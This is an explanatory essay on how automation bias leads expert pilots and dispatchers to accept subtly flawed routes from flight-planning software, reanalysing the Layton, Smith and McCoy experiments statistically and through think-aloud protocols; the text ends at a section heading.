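# How Subtle Errors in Automated Planning Aids Mislead Expert Operators

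## Planning aids, and what makes an error in one hard to notice

A planning aid is software that proposes a course of action, such as a route or a schedule, for a person to accept, change or reject. Examples range from phone apps that offer drivers a choice of routes home to tools that help airline crews steer around storms. Professional users are usually experts who are responsible for the result. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked when experts notice that a proposal is bad. A common answer is that experts reject proposals that are plainly wrong but adopt flawed ones when the flaw is hard to see. This answer depends on what "hard to see" means.

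### What the software takes in and what it leaves out

En-route flight planning means changing the route of an aircraft that is already in the air. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, describe an aid for pilots and for dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. The program used the aircraft's position, the network of airways, the winds, and weather charts for the present and for one hour ahead. The user could set a destination and limits on turbulence and precipitation. The program then searched for the shortest route within those limits and calculated the altitudes that would burn the least fuel. It displayed the route as a line on a map, with a log of each leg and the arrival time, distance and fuel left at the end. It could show up to four plans together. On one sample screen, the quickest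 of four routes took 3 hours 55 minutes and left 13,054 pounds of fuel, while the slowest took 4 hours 43 minutes and left 7,353 pounds.

The route search finds the route r that minimises length(r), subject to turbulence(r, F) ≤ a and precipitation(r, F) ≤ b. Here a and b are the user's limits, and F is the weather in the program's data, including forecasts. The aircraft will fly through the actual weather, which is not part of this calculation. Layton and colleagues' program did not account for the chance that the forecast was wrong.

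TAP, a later cockpit aid from NASA, works in a similar way. According to Tech Briefs, it optimises a route for fuel burn or flight time while avoiding known traffic, weather and restricted airspace, and the pilot may then ask air traffic control for the new route. Like any program, it cannot steer clear of an aircraft that is missing from its data.

A fuller model of the problem would help, but it could not capture everything a planner considers. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues list what a proper model would need to include: the weather along every possible route and the uncertainty of each forecast, passengers' connections, crew availability, the state of each airport where the aircraft could land, and the same information for every other aircraft whose path might interact with this one. They call even that list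 simplified. Controllers can also make exceptions to some rules. Over the continental United States, 33,000 feet was an eastbound-only altitude, but a controller might let a westbound flight use it if there was no eastbound traffic nearby. A planner also has to trade safety, fuel, time and comfort against each other. Smith and colleagues found it unclear how even human planners do this, so a programmer cannot write that trade-off into the model.

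The result is brittleness, a system's tendency to give poor answers in situations its designers did not foresee or model. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, trace it to four sources: designers cannot anticipate every scenario, and they may knowingly simplify the task to save money or time, misjudge how the system will behave in some situation, or make a mistake in building it. Treating a forecast as certain looks like a deliberate simplification, since aviation software designers know that forecasts can be wrong.

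The usual safeguard, which Smith, McCoy and Layton call a "safety valve", is to have a person make the final decision. European law relies on the same safeguard. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, point out that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation all but forbids fully automated decisions about people, while systems that only advise a human decision-maker face much lighter rules. Relying on this safeguard assumes that the person will notice what the software missed and that the software's proposal won't impair the person's own judgement. The flight-planning experiments with pilots and dispatchers cast doubt on both assumptions.

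### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A writer who stops proofreading because the spell checker is on shows this bias, whether or not a mistake gets through. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation gave no prompt, as when the writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the software underlined nothing. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver turns into a closed road because the app's route goes that way. Planning aids mostly lead to commission errors, since they propose a course of action.

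*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research and defines it a little differently, as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. The difference matters for planning because this definition covers a pilot who disregards a storm on the screen but not one who never opens the weather chart.

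Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covered both cases in a 2010 review. They attributed bias to how people divide their limited attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the system. Later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, as Hondrich and Ruschemeier summarise them, distinguished three ways it can happen. People may withdraw attention and leave their cross-checks unfinished, see the contrary information and discount it, or look straight at it without taking it in. The operator clicks "accept" in all three, so counting wrong acceptances does not show which one occurred.

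Attention may not fully explain automation bias either. Hondrich and Ruschemeier also cite studies in which the bias appeared when people had only one task, which suggests social causes. People may credit the software with superior analysis, or feel that it shares the responsibility. Hondrich and Ruschemeier think both kinds of cause probably operate, which seems the safest reading, since few studies could separate them.

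It therefore helps to use the word "overreliance", which means accepting advice that one should have rejected, whatever the reason. A traveller who books a connection with six minutes to change trains, at a station where the walk takes ten, has over-relied on the journey planner, but the booking does not show whether the traveller trusted the planner, was in a hurry, or misread the station map. In a 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, reported lower average trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper suggests that they may have done so because the advice looked plausible, saved effort, or was hard to verify independently, and only the last of these reasons concerns how hard the error was to detect.

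### When an error is subtle

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether a proposal is sound. An obvious error takes almost no time or effort to find, because it is visible in the proposal itself or an outside signal flags it. To find a subtle error, a person has to look up further evidence, reason about an unstated assumption or run a specific test.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tried most directly to connect the effort of checking with automation bias. They searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automation. Participants in a qualifying study had to be able to verify the automation and to do the task by hand. Of 890 papers, 40 met the criteria, six of them in health care. Lyell and Coiera then rated each task for verification complexity, which Hondrich and Ruschemeier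 report as the number of steps a person must take to acquire, transform, interpret or use information when checking an output.

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, contrary to the previously prevailing view in human factors that it occurs only when people do several at once. In single tasks, it typically appeared when people had to diagnose something rather than monitor it and when verification was complex. This pattern is suggestive, but the studies differed in many other ways, so it cannot show that adding steps to a check causes more people to skip it. Lyell and Coiera also describe the literature as fragmented and note that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

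It is still useful to count the steps needed to check a proposal. A pilot can read a proposed route in one glance, but checking one that passes close to a storm takes much longer. In Layton and colleagues' aid, the log showed a one-word summary of the worst turbulence on each leg, and the pilot had to click on the word to read the reports behind it. To check the route properly, the pilot would also have to bring up the current and forecast radar, move the display forward to see where the aircraft would be an hour later, judge how far the storm might stray from its forecast path, and decide whether the remaining margin was enough.

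Simple arithmetic shows why people might skip a check that would reveal a flaw in a proposal. Let c be the effort the check takes, p the person's estimate of the chance that the proposal is flawed, and L the loss from acting on a flawed proposal, measured on the same scale as c. The check is worth making when p × L is greater than c. An obvious error pushes p close to 1 before the person makes the check. A subtle error leaves p where it was, which is low if the aid is usually right. Some overreliance could therefore come from a reasonable policy that happens to fail, without any lapse of attention. The effort of checking can also be large. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a paper on supervising AI programs that carry out computer tasks, cites work in which users of systems with cumbersome communication either put less effort into verifying or spent longer on it than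 the task itself would have taken them.

Subtle errors in plans come in at least three forms, and each needs a different check.

A planning aid may calculate correctly from a false assumption. For example, it may find the shortest route that avoids a forecast storm, but the storm then takes a different path. Rechecking the calculation will not reveal the error, so the operator has to check what the program assumed.

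An error can be hard to notice when the wrong figure is still within the normal range. On the sample screen described above, two of the four routes left 13,054 and 12,786 pounds of fuel, a difference of 268 pounds. An error of 300 pounds in either figure could change which route appears to leave more fuel, yet the figure would look normal. A reading of 130,540 pounds would be obviously wrong, but only an independent calculation or a second source would expose the smaller error.

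A plan may also meet every criterion the aid displays but fail one it doesn't. The route constraints in Layton and colleagues' aid covered turbulence, precipitation and destination, so a route could satisfy all of them and still make forty passengers miss their connections. Hondrich and Ruschemeier give an example from the courts, involving a risk score rather than a plan. American judges using COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, did not know that its more than 130 inputs left out the severity of the crime, so they probably left it out of their own assessments too. Examining the score more closely would not have revealed the omission.

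Whether an operator notices an error also depends on the operator's experience, the display and the time available. A pilot who has often watched summer storms drift off their forecast track may doubt the route at once, while a newcomer may not. A map that drew the forecast as a wide band instead of a sharp edge would lead both to doubt it. With only two minutes to decide, neither may get around to checking the radar. Hondrich and Ruschemeier sort such influences into the system, the user and the context, and argue that the weakest of the three sets the limit, so a clear display doesn't help someone who is too tired to read it. The idea is plausible, but their evidence is that changing factors of each type has affected automation bias in separate studies, which would also happen if the factors' effects simply added up.

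Their warning that the factors interact is better supported. Some studies they cite found that explanations made automation bias worse because users came to trust the system too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a related concern that generative AI's fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than the output warrants, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

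If "subtle" just means "the sort of error people miss", then the claim that people miss subtle errors is true by definition, and no experiment can test it. Experimenters can avoid this by defining subtlety as the effort needed to check for an error, provided they measure that effort separately from whether operators miss the error. For instance, they could count the steps in a check, or time how long comparable experts need to find the flaw once they know there is one.

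### Task difficulty, visibility and warnings

Studies often conflate how hard the task is, how visible the error is, and whether something external flags it, although these can vary independently. Finding a way through a line of six storms is difficult, but an operator can reject a proposed route through the middle of one after a glance at the map. Choosing to go north or south of a single storm is easy, but the proposal may still rest on a bad forecast, which a glance at the map wouldn't reveal.

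*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested prescribing software that alerts clinicians to possible errors. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert (omission errors) and acted on alerts that were clinically incorrect (commission errors). Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected these errors. Correct alerts greatly reduced the number of prescribing errors. A more complicated case may not make a wrong alert harder to check, or the complex cases in the study may not have been complex enough to matter. Either way, researchers cannot assume that making a task harder also makes the errors in it harder to notice.

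The alerts also make it harder to say which errors are obvious. An error that comes with a correct warning is easy to catch, but the person may be responding to the warning rather than to anything they noticed in the plan. Without the warning, the same error may be subtle. Warnings are also automated advice and can be wrong.

### Two claims, and the evidence each would need

The common view is that experts reject or repair a proposed plan when its errors are obvious, but are drawn towards a flawed plan when the error is subtle.

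An experiment could support the claim about obvious errors only if it gave experts plainly bad proposals mixed with good ones and counted how often they rejected each kind. The good ones are essential because a pilot who distrusts all software and rejects everything would catch every error. The experiment would also have to record whether the flaw was visible in the plan itself or an alarm pointed it out.

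Showing that subtle errors mislead operators also requires knowing how many would have chosen the same flawed plan unaided, since a hard case can lead people to a poor plan without any help from a computer. Let H₁ be the share of people who end up with the flawed plan when the aid proposes it and the flaw is hidden, and H₀ the share who choose it without seeing a proposal. The pull of the proposal is H₁ − H₀, and a value well above zero means that the aid is leading people to choose the flawed plan.

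To show that subtlety is responsible, the experimenter also needs a matching pair of groups, V₁ and V₀, who face an equally serious but visible flaw in an equally hard task. If the claim is right, H₁ − H₀ will be larger than V₁ − V₀. The flight-planning experiment with airline pilots compared those who had the computer's suggestion with those who did not, but it did not vary how obvious the error was, so it bears only on H₁ − H₀.

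## The flight-planning experiment with airline pilots and dispatchers

Layton and colleagues studied how a computer's suggestion changes the way a pilot explores and judges possible routes. They recruited thirty commercial pilots, all men, from eight major airlines. On average, the pilots had flown 9,300 hours for airlines and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of their planning program, and all thirty worked through the same four flights in the same order. On each flight, thunderstorms threatened the planned route and the pilot had to decide what the aircraft should do. A session lasted about three hours, roughly half of which was training.

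*Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report written while the study was still running, gives more details of the procedure. The program simulated the speed and fuel consumption of a Boeing 757 and logged every action with its time, and the pilots talked aloud as they planned. At the end, the researchers asked each pilot to assess the full range of routes for each flight, including ones he had not explored. This gave the pilots a chance to disagree with the researchers about which routes were poor.

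### Three versions of one program

In the sketching-only version, the pilot drew each route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that airways connect. The program then calculated the altitudes, arrival time and fuel for that route, but never proposed a route itself.

The second version kept the sketching tool and added a search for the shortest route within limits the pilot chose. The search ran only when he asked for it.

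The third version had both tools and displayed a suggestion as soon as the flight loaded. The program generated this suggestion using the strictest possible limits: no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination. Under the instructions, pilots could accept the suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own.

All three groups could open the same weather displays. The versions differed only in whether the user or the tool produced the first alternative route and when it appeared, so any difference between the groups' choices is due to those factors or to chance. The comparison is clearest between the sketching-only and automatic groups, because pilots in the middle group set their own limits and did not all see the same proposal. Some may have seen none.

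### Two flights with sound suggestions

Case 1 was a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. A solid line of thunderstorms with tops at 37,000 feet had moved across the route. The researchers had set the aircraft's ceiling at 33,000 feet, so the pilots had to go round, and all thirty went north. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups with the search tool chose the computer's route, which turned south fairly close to the storm. Two of the ten sketching-only pilots chose that route, and six picked one that stayed further north. Layton and colleagues report that if the versions had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance fewer than four times in a thousand (p < 0.004).

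The sketching-only pilots also tried more options. Four of the ten drew plans from more than one solution class (a group of plans that share one basic choice, here whether to go north or south of the storm). None of the other twenty pilots did. Six sketching-only pilots worked out more than one specific route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

Layton and colleagues considered the computer's route reasonable, along with the more cautious routes. Two of the sketching-only pilots left the original path later than they should have, which wasted fuel, while the program found an efficient point to turn. Case 1 is good evidence that a suggestion can influence experienced pilots, but we can't conclude from it whether they would follow a bad one.

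The researchers had not expected the sketching-only pilots to stay further north. They had predicted in general terms that an automatic suggestion would make pilots think less about whether the forecast might be wrong, but they failed to notice that this applied to Case 1, a flight they had built themselves. They had made the same oversight they were studying, and wrote that, as designers, they had unintentionally "mimicked" the pilots in the automatic group.

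In Case 2, from Oakland to Joliet, the suggestion helped. A solid line of storms lay ahead, and the pilot could pass north or south of it. The southern storm looked smaller on the radar, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as did nine of the ten with search on request. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots went south, on routes that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer (p < 0.044). Three sketching-only pilots never opened the wind display, so they did not know about the headwinds.

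In the search-on-request group, nine of the ten pilots avoided this mistake by going north, but only three opened the wind display, so at least six chose the better direction without checking the winds. The program had already included the winds in its time and fuel figures, so trusting it saved these pilots some work without making their choice worse.

### Case 3: Cheyenne to San Antonio

On the third flight, the hard one, the pilot faced storms scattered over a large area two minutes after leaving Cheyenne. Their tops were between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest was directly in his path. The forecast showed the storms moving north and slightly east. The researchers took the weather from real data and chose the case because the program's automatic suggestion for it was poor.

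The program could return two different routes, depending on the limits:

| Limits on turbulence and precipitation | Route returned |
|---|---|
| None of either | Eastern, between two severe storms |
| Light levels of both | Western |

With the strictest limits, the search rejected any route with even light turbulence or light precipitation in the forecast. That eliminated the western route but left the eastern one, because the forecast showed clear air between the two storms. When the pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation, the program returned the western route instead. The eastern route still met these looser limits, so the western one must have been shorter if the search worked as described. A pilot who asked for the smoothest possible flight therefore got a longer and more dangerous route.

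The eastern route was dangerous because Texas summer storms are volatile. The two storms could grow and merge, closing the gap, and the route passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense cell. The program's calculation left out these risks because it treated the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues call the route questionable both in itself and compared with the alternatives.

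In the notation used earlier, the program required precipitation(r, F) ≤ b, where r is the route, F the forecast and b the user's limit. A planner who allows for a wrong forecast would ask for something more like

P[precipitation(r, W) > b] ≤ ε,

where W is the weather that actually develops and ε is the largest risk the planner will accept. Some invented numbers show how far apart these two requirements can be. Suppose a route passes ten miles from the forecast edge of a storm on each side, and forecast errors in the position of an edge follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 miles. Each storm then has about a 25% chance of reaching the route. If the two errors are independent, the chance that at least one storm does so is about 44%. For a route sixty miles from the nearest storm, the risk is below one in ten thousand. The program would give both routes the same score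 for precipitation, namely none.

The poor eastern route was chosen by one of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes, three of the ten who could request a search, and four of the ten who saw the route automatically. Smith and McCoy report that the four in the automatic group concluded in interviews afterwards that their choice had been very poor. They evidently had the knowledge to reject the route but did not use it in time.

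All thirty pilots, including these four, opened the radar display in Case 3. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out plans from more than one solution class, compared with five in the sketching-only group and three in the search-on-request group (p < 0.022). In Case 1, by contrast, only sketching-only pilots had done so. At least three of the four automatic-group pilots who chose the eastern route must therefore have worked out an alternative from another class and rejected it, in several cases because the forecast showed moderate turbulence late in the flight. Layton and colleagues conclude that blind acceptance cannot explain the result, and these counts support that conclusion.

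The sketching-only group avoided the computer's mistake more often but had a harder time finding a good route. The pilot in this group who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. Another took the aircraft east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. A third made six attempts before he settled on a plan.

The result also depends on a default setting. If the designers had set the program to tolerate light turbulence and light precipitation, it would have automatically suggested the western route in Case 3, and the same version might have helped pilots there as it did in Case 2. So the danger came from showing pilots a plan early without showing them the better plan that the program's limit had ruled out.

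### Case 4, and how far the suggestion moved pilots each time

The last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had a single storm near Dallas on its route. The computer suggested passing north of the storm. This was shorter than going south, but the storm was moving slowly north-east, and pilots usually fly upwind of thunderstorms. Going south took three minutes longer and used 368 pounds more fuel, about 2%. Five pilots in each of the first two groups and seven in the automatic group went north. Ten of the thirty went south, and one in each group kept to the original route at a higher altitude. Layton and colleagues regard both directions as reasonable and attribute the choice to differences between pilots. They found no strong evidence that the version of the planning aid mattered on this flight, perhaps because there were few plausible routes to choose from.

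The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group ended up with the computer's suggested plan or one in the same direction. The last column is the automatic group's share minus the sketching-only group's share.

| Case | Plan counted | Sketching only | Search on request | Automatic suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 | 70 points |
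| 2 | Any northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 | 40 points |
| 3 | Computer's eastern route (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 30 points |
| 4 | Northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 | 20 points |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Case 1 counts only one particular route, and the difference would be zero if it counted everyone who went north. Even so, the table shows that the poor suggestion in Case 3 did not influence pilots unusually strongly, although Case 3 on its own can easily give that impression. Of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the suggestion, six rejected it, whereas only one of ten had rejected the computer's route in Case 1. Perhaps they noticed that something was wrong with it, or perhaps Case 3 simply offered more competing routes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the weather, choices and suggestion were different for every flight.

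The fixed order of the cases may also have made pilots in the automatic group more willing to accept the suggestion in Case 3, because they had already seen two good ones. If so, the effect is probably stronger in an airline, where a pilot might see hundreds of good suggestions before a bad one. The researchers could have checked this by giving some pilots Case 3 first.

### How much weight eight choices can bear

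Layton and colleagues report significance tests for the route choices in Cases 1 and 2 but not in Case 3. The omission matters because the striking figures come from Case 3. Smith and colleagues state in the abstract of their longer report on the same experiment that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That ratio compares four pilots with one, and it would have fallen to two if one more pilot using the sketching-only design had gone east.

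Fisher's exact test suits numbers this small. Across the sketching-only and automatic groups, five of twenty pilots chose the eastern route. If those five would have chosen it whichever version they used, only random assignment determined how they were split between the groups. There are 15,504 ways to pick five pilots out of twenty. Exactly four of the five are in the automatic group in 2,100 of these, and all five are in 252. The probability of at least four being in that group is therefore 2,352 / 15,504, or about 0.15. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p of about 0.30. The researchers predicted that some pilots in the automatic group would choose the eastern route, so the one-sided figure is defensible, but 0.15 is still weak evidence.

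A chi-square test comparing all three groups at once reproduces the published p-value of 0.044 for the Case 2 choices, but it doesn't help with Case 3, where it also gives about 0.30.

The suggestion may still have had an effect, because ten pilots per group is too few to detect anything but a huge one. With one poor choice in the sketching-only group, seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group would have had to choose the eastern route for a two-sided test to give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The best estimate of the difference is 30 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 60. The researchers would have needed thirty to forty pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points.

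A separate problem is that the interim and final counts for the middle group, which had search on request, do not match. When Smith and McCoy wrote their progress report, they had tested 27 of the thirty pilots. For Case 3 they counted four poor choices among ten pilots in the automatic group, one among seven in the sketching-only group and none among nine in the middle group. The final paper gives three among ten for the middle group, but the one added pilot could account for only one of those three. Either the researchers reclassified at least two routes, or they replaced or regrouped some pilots, or one of the reports contains an error. The Case 4 totals are consistent, going from fifteen north, nine south and three on the original route in the interim report to seventeen, ten and three in the final paper.

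The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between sketching-only and automatic pilots, but it does affect conclusions about the suggestion's timing. In the interim figures, four of the ten pilots who automatically received the suggestion chose the poor route, compared with one of sixteen in the other two groups combined (two-sided p of about 0.055). This seems to identify the automatic display as the cause. In the final figures, the proportions are four of ten and four of twenty, and p rises to about 0.38. The final paper therefore provides little reason to think that an automatic suggestion misleads pilots more than one they request.

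Cases 1 and 2 strengthen the argument that suggestions mislead pilots. In both, the computer's involvement clearly changed which routes pilots chose. It would be odd if this influence disappeared whenever the suggestion was bad, and the direction of the Case 3 result fits with it persisting. The size of the effect is much less certain. Layton and colleagues overstate even their own result when they write that the design could "induce" 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan, since 10% chose the same plan with no suggestion. The difference is 30 percentage points, with the wide margin given above.

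The researchers found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience, or their experience with computers. With so few pilots, though, they could have missed a moderate relationship. They also had no novices for comparison, so they couldn't test whether experts resist bad suggestions better than beginners do.

### The dispatchers and the 1997 analysis

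In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) describe the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers instead of pilots. They asked when the computer's suggestions help or harm a dispatcher's planning, and how the suggestions change the dispatcher's thinking. They also examined whether the program's design worked in practice, and how well dispatchers judge a situation that calls for a new plan and find a suitable one.

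In 1997 Smith, McCoy and Layton covered both the dispatchers and the thirty pilots in one paper. They concluded that a recommendation that appears early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how the person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. They add that when the program's brittleness produces a poor recommendation, this influence can push the person strongly towards a poor decision.

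How much the dispatchers strengthen the case depends on how many in each group chose the eastern route for the Cheyenne flight. Suppose nine dispatchers used each version and behaved much as the pilots did, with one of nine choosing that route in the sketching-only group and four of nine in the automatic group. Combined with the pilots, the totals would be two of nineteen and eight of nineteen, with a two-sided p of about 0.06. A replication that went as well as one could reasonably expect would therefore have moved the result from weak to borderline. A larger gap among the dispatchers would have settled the question, while a smaller one would have left the evidence about as weak as before.

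Repeating the experiment with dispatchers tested whether the effect is limited to pilots. But the dispatchers saw the same poor suggestion as the pilots, so the two studies together cover 57 professionals and only one bad plan. Other bad plans might have misled far more of them, or none.

### Where the contrast with obvious errors comes from

Layton and colleagues included only one poor suggestion across their four flights, so they could not test whether pilots catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, and they did not claim that pilots do. In their 1997 abstract, Smith, McCoy and Layton attribute the effect to a recommendation that comes early, and they do not contrast hidden errors with obvious ones either. Anyone who cites this experiment as evidence for that contrast needs another source for the claim that pilots catch obvious errors.

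The 1994 paper did not compare more and less visible errors within one task. The closest it came was a prediction that an automatic suggestion might draw pilots into the computer's "world", so that they failed to use what they knew about unreliable forecasts. The researchers included Case 3 to test this. The prediction concerns knowledge that people have but don't apply, and it could hold even for flaws that are quite easy to see. Lyell and Coiera's later review did not make this comparison either, since it rated the complexity of whole tasks rather than the visibility of different errors within one task.

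The flaw in the eastern route may not have been subtle. It was arguably subtle because the route met every limit the program had applied, and a pilot could see the danger only by questioning an unstated assumption about the forecast. But the map showed the route running between two severe storms, and every pilot had opened the radar. Nine of the ten sketching-only pilots chose a different route, though they may never have considered this one. The pilots who picked it after an automatic suggestion recognised in the interviews that it was poor, which suggests that the flaw was not hard to find once someone asked them to look. Layton and colleagues did not measure how long pilots needed to find the flaw, or how many would find it if told that the route had a problem.

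The program could not have produced obvious errors for comparison by itself. With its default limits, it discarded every route on which the forecast showed rain or turbulence, so any bad weather on its suggested routes had to be missing from its data. To compare errors caused by missing data with obvious ones, an experimenter would have had to override the search, insert a plainly bad route, such as one through the 43,000-foot storm south of Cheyenne, and count how many pilots accepted it.

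## What pilots said aloud while accepting or rejecting the poor route

What the pilots said as they planned is the best evidence of how a pilot with the radar in front of him came to choose a gap between two severe storms, which the counts of final routes don't explain. Researchers call a record of what people say while working on a problem a think-aloud protocol, and use it to trace their reasoning. Smith and McCoy explain that the team videotaped everything the pilots said and did at the computer, and settled on categories for coding it before collecting any data. The categories came from the researchers' predictions, for example that a pilot might fixate on one plan or use a rule of thumb to narrow his search.

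The published accounts identify each pilot by a letter and a number. S means sketching only, C means search on request (for "constraints", the researchers' term for the search limits), and A means automatic suggestion.

### A choice at one waypoint

On the Portland flight, Case 1, all thirty pilots went north of the storm, and their routes differed mainly in where they went after the navigational fix at Dupree, South Dakota (DPR on the map). A pilot could continue east to Redwood Falls, Minnesota, and stay well clear of the storm, or turn towards the destination immediately by way of Sioux Falls, which saved fuel but took the aircraft close to the storm's forecast position.

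Pilots who sketched their own route had to choose that leg themselves, so they zoomed in on the area, and the enlarged map showed how near the Sioux Falls leg ran to the storm. Layton and colleagues argue that seeing this while choosing a leg led pilots to wonder whether the storm might move further north or east than forecast, and so to choose Redwood Falls. They quote pilots in this group who stayed further north, including "If the system moved further north" and "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go". The article prints these as two statements, but Smith and colleagues run them together as one in their longer report, so a single pilot may have made both. Neither account gives the number of pilots who said aloud that the storm might move further than forecast.

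Of the twenty pilots with the search tool, eighteen looked at the finished route on the map of the whole country and decided it was fine. Pilot C4 asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, and the program returned the northern one. "Now I want to check and make sure," he said. He saw from the arrival time and fuel figures that the flight was shorter and left plenty in the tanks, and he selected the route. He checked only the program's own figures and never mentioned that the forecast behind them might be wrong.

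Pilot A9, who saw the same route automatically, considered much more information. He opened the radar and the winds, thought about the passengers' comfort, and compared times and distances. But he always compared the suggestion with the original route, which ran through heavy precipitation in a line of thunderstorms, so almost any detour would look good. He concluded, "I really can't see any better way I could plan it right now." The instructions may have encouraged him to compare the two routes by offering the original plan as one of the options.

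*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, describes the general pattern as reasoning backward from a recommendation. It proposes instead a system that helps the pilot evaluate the surroundings throughout the flight, so that he reasons forward to a decision. Bainbridge (1983) may explain why the direction matters. Bainbridge argues that operators who control a process remember the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about it, and that these help them in later situations. A pilot who receives a complete route lacks the results he would have gained by building it leg by leg, so he has to start from the map.

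The record of which displays pilots opened helps narrow down the explanation. In Case 1, nearly everyone looked at the radar. All ten sketching-only pilots displayed the airways, as did nine of the ten with search on request, but only five of the ten in the automatic group. If seeing the airways were enough to make a pilot question the forecast, the search-on-request group should have chosen much as the sketching-only group did. Instead, nine of them took the computer's route, as in the automatic group. This fits Layton and colleagues' narrower claim that pilots began to doubt the forecast when they had to pick the next leg from a close-up view.

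Sketching did not always have this effect. Two of the ten sketching-only pilots independently drew the same route as the computer, including the leg close to the storm. Pilots who were shown a finished route also sometimes considered the margin. On the Oakland flight, pilot C3 let the computer find a route, judged it far enough from the thunderstorms, and accepted it, remarking that he would keep an eye on them.

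Layton and colleagues had made a general prediction about the risk of automatic suggestions, but they still did not foresee the Case 1 result. This suggests that people can overlook a risk they understand in general. The researchers concluded that designers need to work through each scenario step by step, predicting what users might think and do at every point.

### Pilot A9 on the Cheyenne flight

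In Case 3, nearly all the pilots in the automatic group explored alternatives, but four chose the poor eastern route. A9 is the only one of the four whose session the researchers describe in detail.

One pilot began comparing the eastern route with the original before looking at any weather display. He noted the differences in time, fuel and turbulence, then compared the two routes on weather. Next he sketched a western route of his own, leaving the original path at Amarillo and heading for Roswell. He checked the forecast, which showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and took the eastern one.

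Layton and colleagues identify this as elimination by aspects, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. Someone using it picks one feature that matters, discards every option that fails on it, and repeats this with other features until one option is left. A person looking for a flat might first discard everything above a certain rent, then everything without a balcony. This saves effort because the person never has to decide how much rent a balcony is worth. But an option that fails an early test is discarded, however good it is in other respects.

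The order in which a pilot applies the tests can therefore determine which route he chooses. A pilot who starts with turbulence rejects the western route and keeps the eastern one, while a pilot who starts by asking how much room each route leaves for an error in the forecast rejects the eastern one.

Weighing the two risks avoids this problem. Suppose a planner scores a rough last third of the flight as 10 points of harm and being caught by a severe storm as 1,000. With the invented 44% storm risk from the earlier example, the eastern route would have an expected harm of 440 points. The western route, with its 10 points for turbulence, would be equally bad only if its own storm risk were 43%. These scores are also invented, but a pilot would have to consider turbulence very harmful, or the gap between the storms very safe, to prefer the eastern route.

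Turbulence was also easy to check. The flight log displayed it by default, whereas nothing on the screen showed how far a storm might stray from its forecast position. This probably made pilots more likely to check turbulence first, although the experiment did not vary the default display. Given the program's default limits, the suggested route was also certain to pass this check. When A9 checked the western route for turbulence, he was repeating part of the program's own search, and he ended up agreeing with it.

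Pilot C8, in the search-on-request group, handled almost the same situation differently. He asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, so the program gave him the eastern route that A9 had received automatically. He too sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence towards the end. He raised the altitude of that leg instead of rejecting the route, and then tried to find out what was causing the turbulence. He went back to the eastern route, looked at the weather again, drew a second western route and spent a long time on how the storms were developing. He finally chose his first western route, accepting that he might have to change it as the weather developed.

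C8 treated the turbulence as a fault to repair, and A9 might have been able to do the same, because the aircraft could fly at 33,000 feet, 4,000 feet above the top of the turbulence A9 had seen. The program also returned a western route when the user allowed only light turbulence, which it should not have done if moderate turbulence had been unavoidable there. Some pilots in the automatic group got the western route from such a search, then rejected it when they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes on the turbulence display. They may have rejected it because of conditions the aircraft would not have met.

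Elimination by aspects explains why these pilots dropped the western route, but not why they then settled on the eastern one rather than looking for a third. Layton and colleagues call this acceptance by default. The pilots saw no other plausible alternative, so they went back to the suggested route, and they showed no sign of considering how uncertain the weather around it was. The suggestion was already on the screen as a complete plan, and a pilot could choose it without deciding that it was good.

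This makes the automatic group's extra exploration less reassuring. Drawing an alternative protects a pilot only if he judges the suggested route by the same standards. A9 applied a test that the western route failed, but he seems never to have asked the question that would have counted against the eastern route.

### The same route without a suggestion

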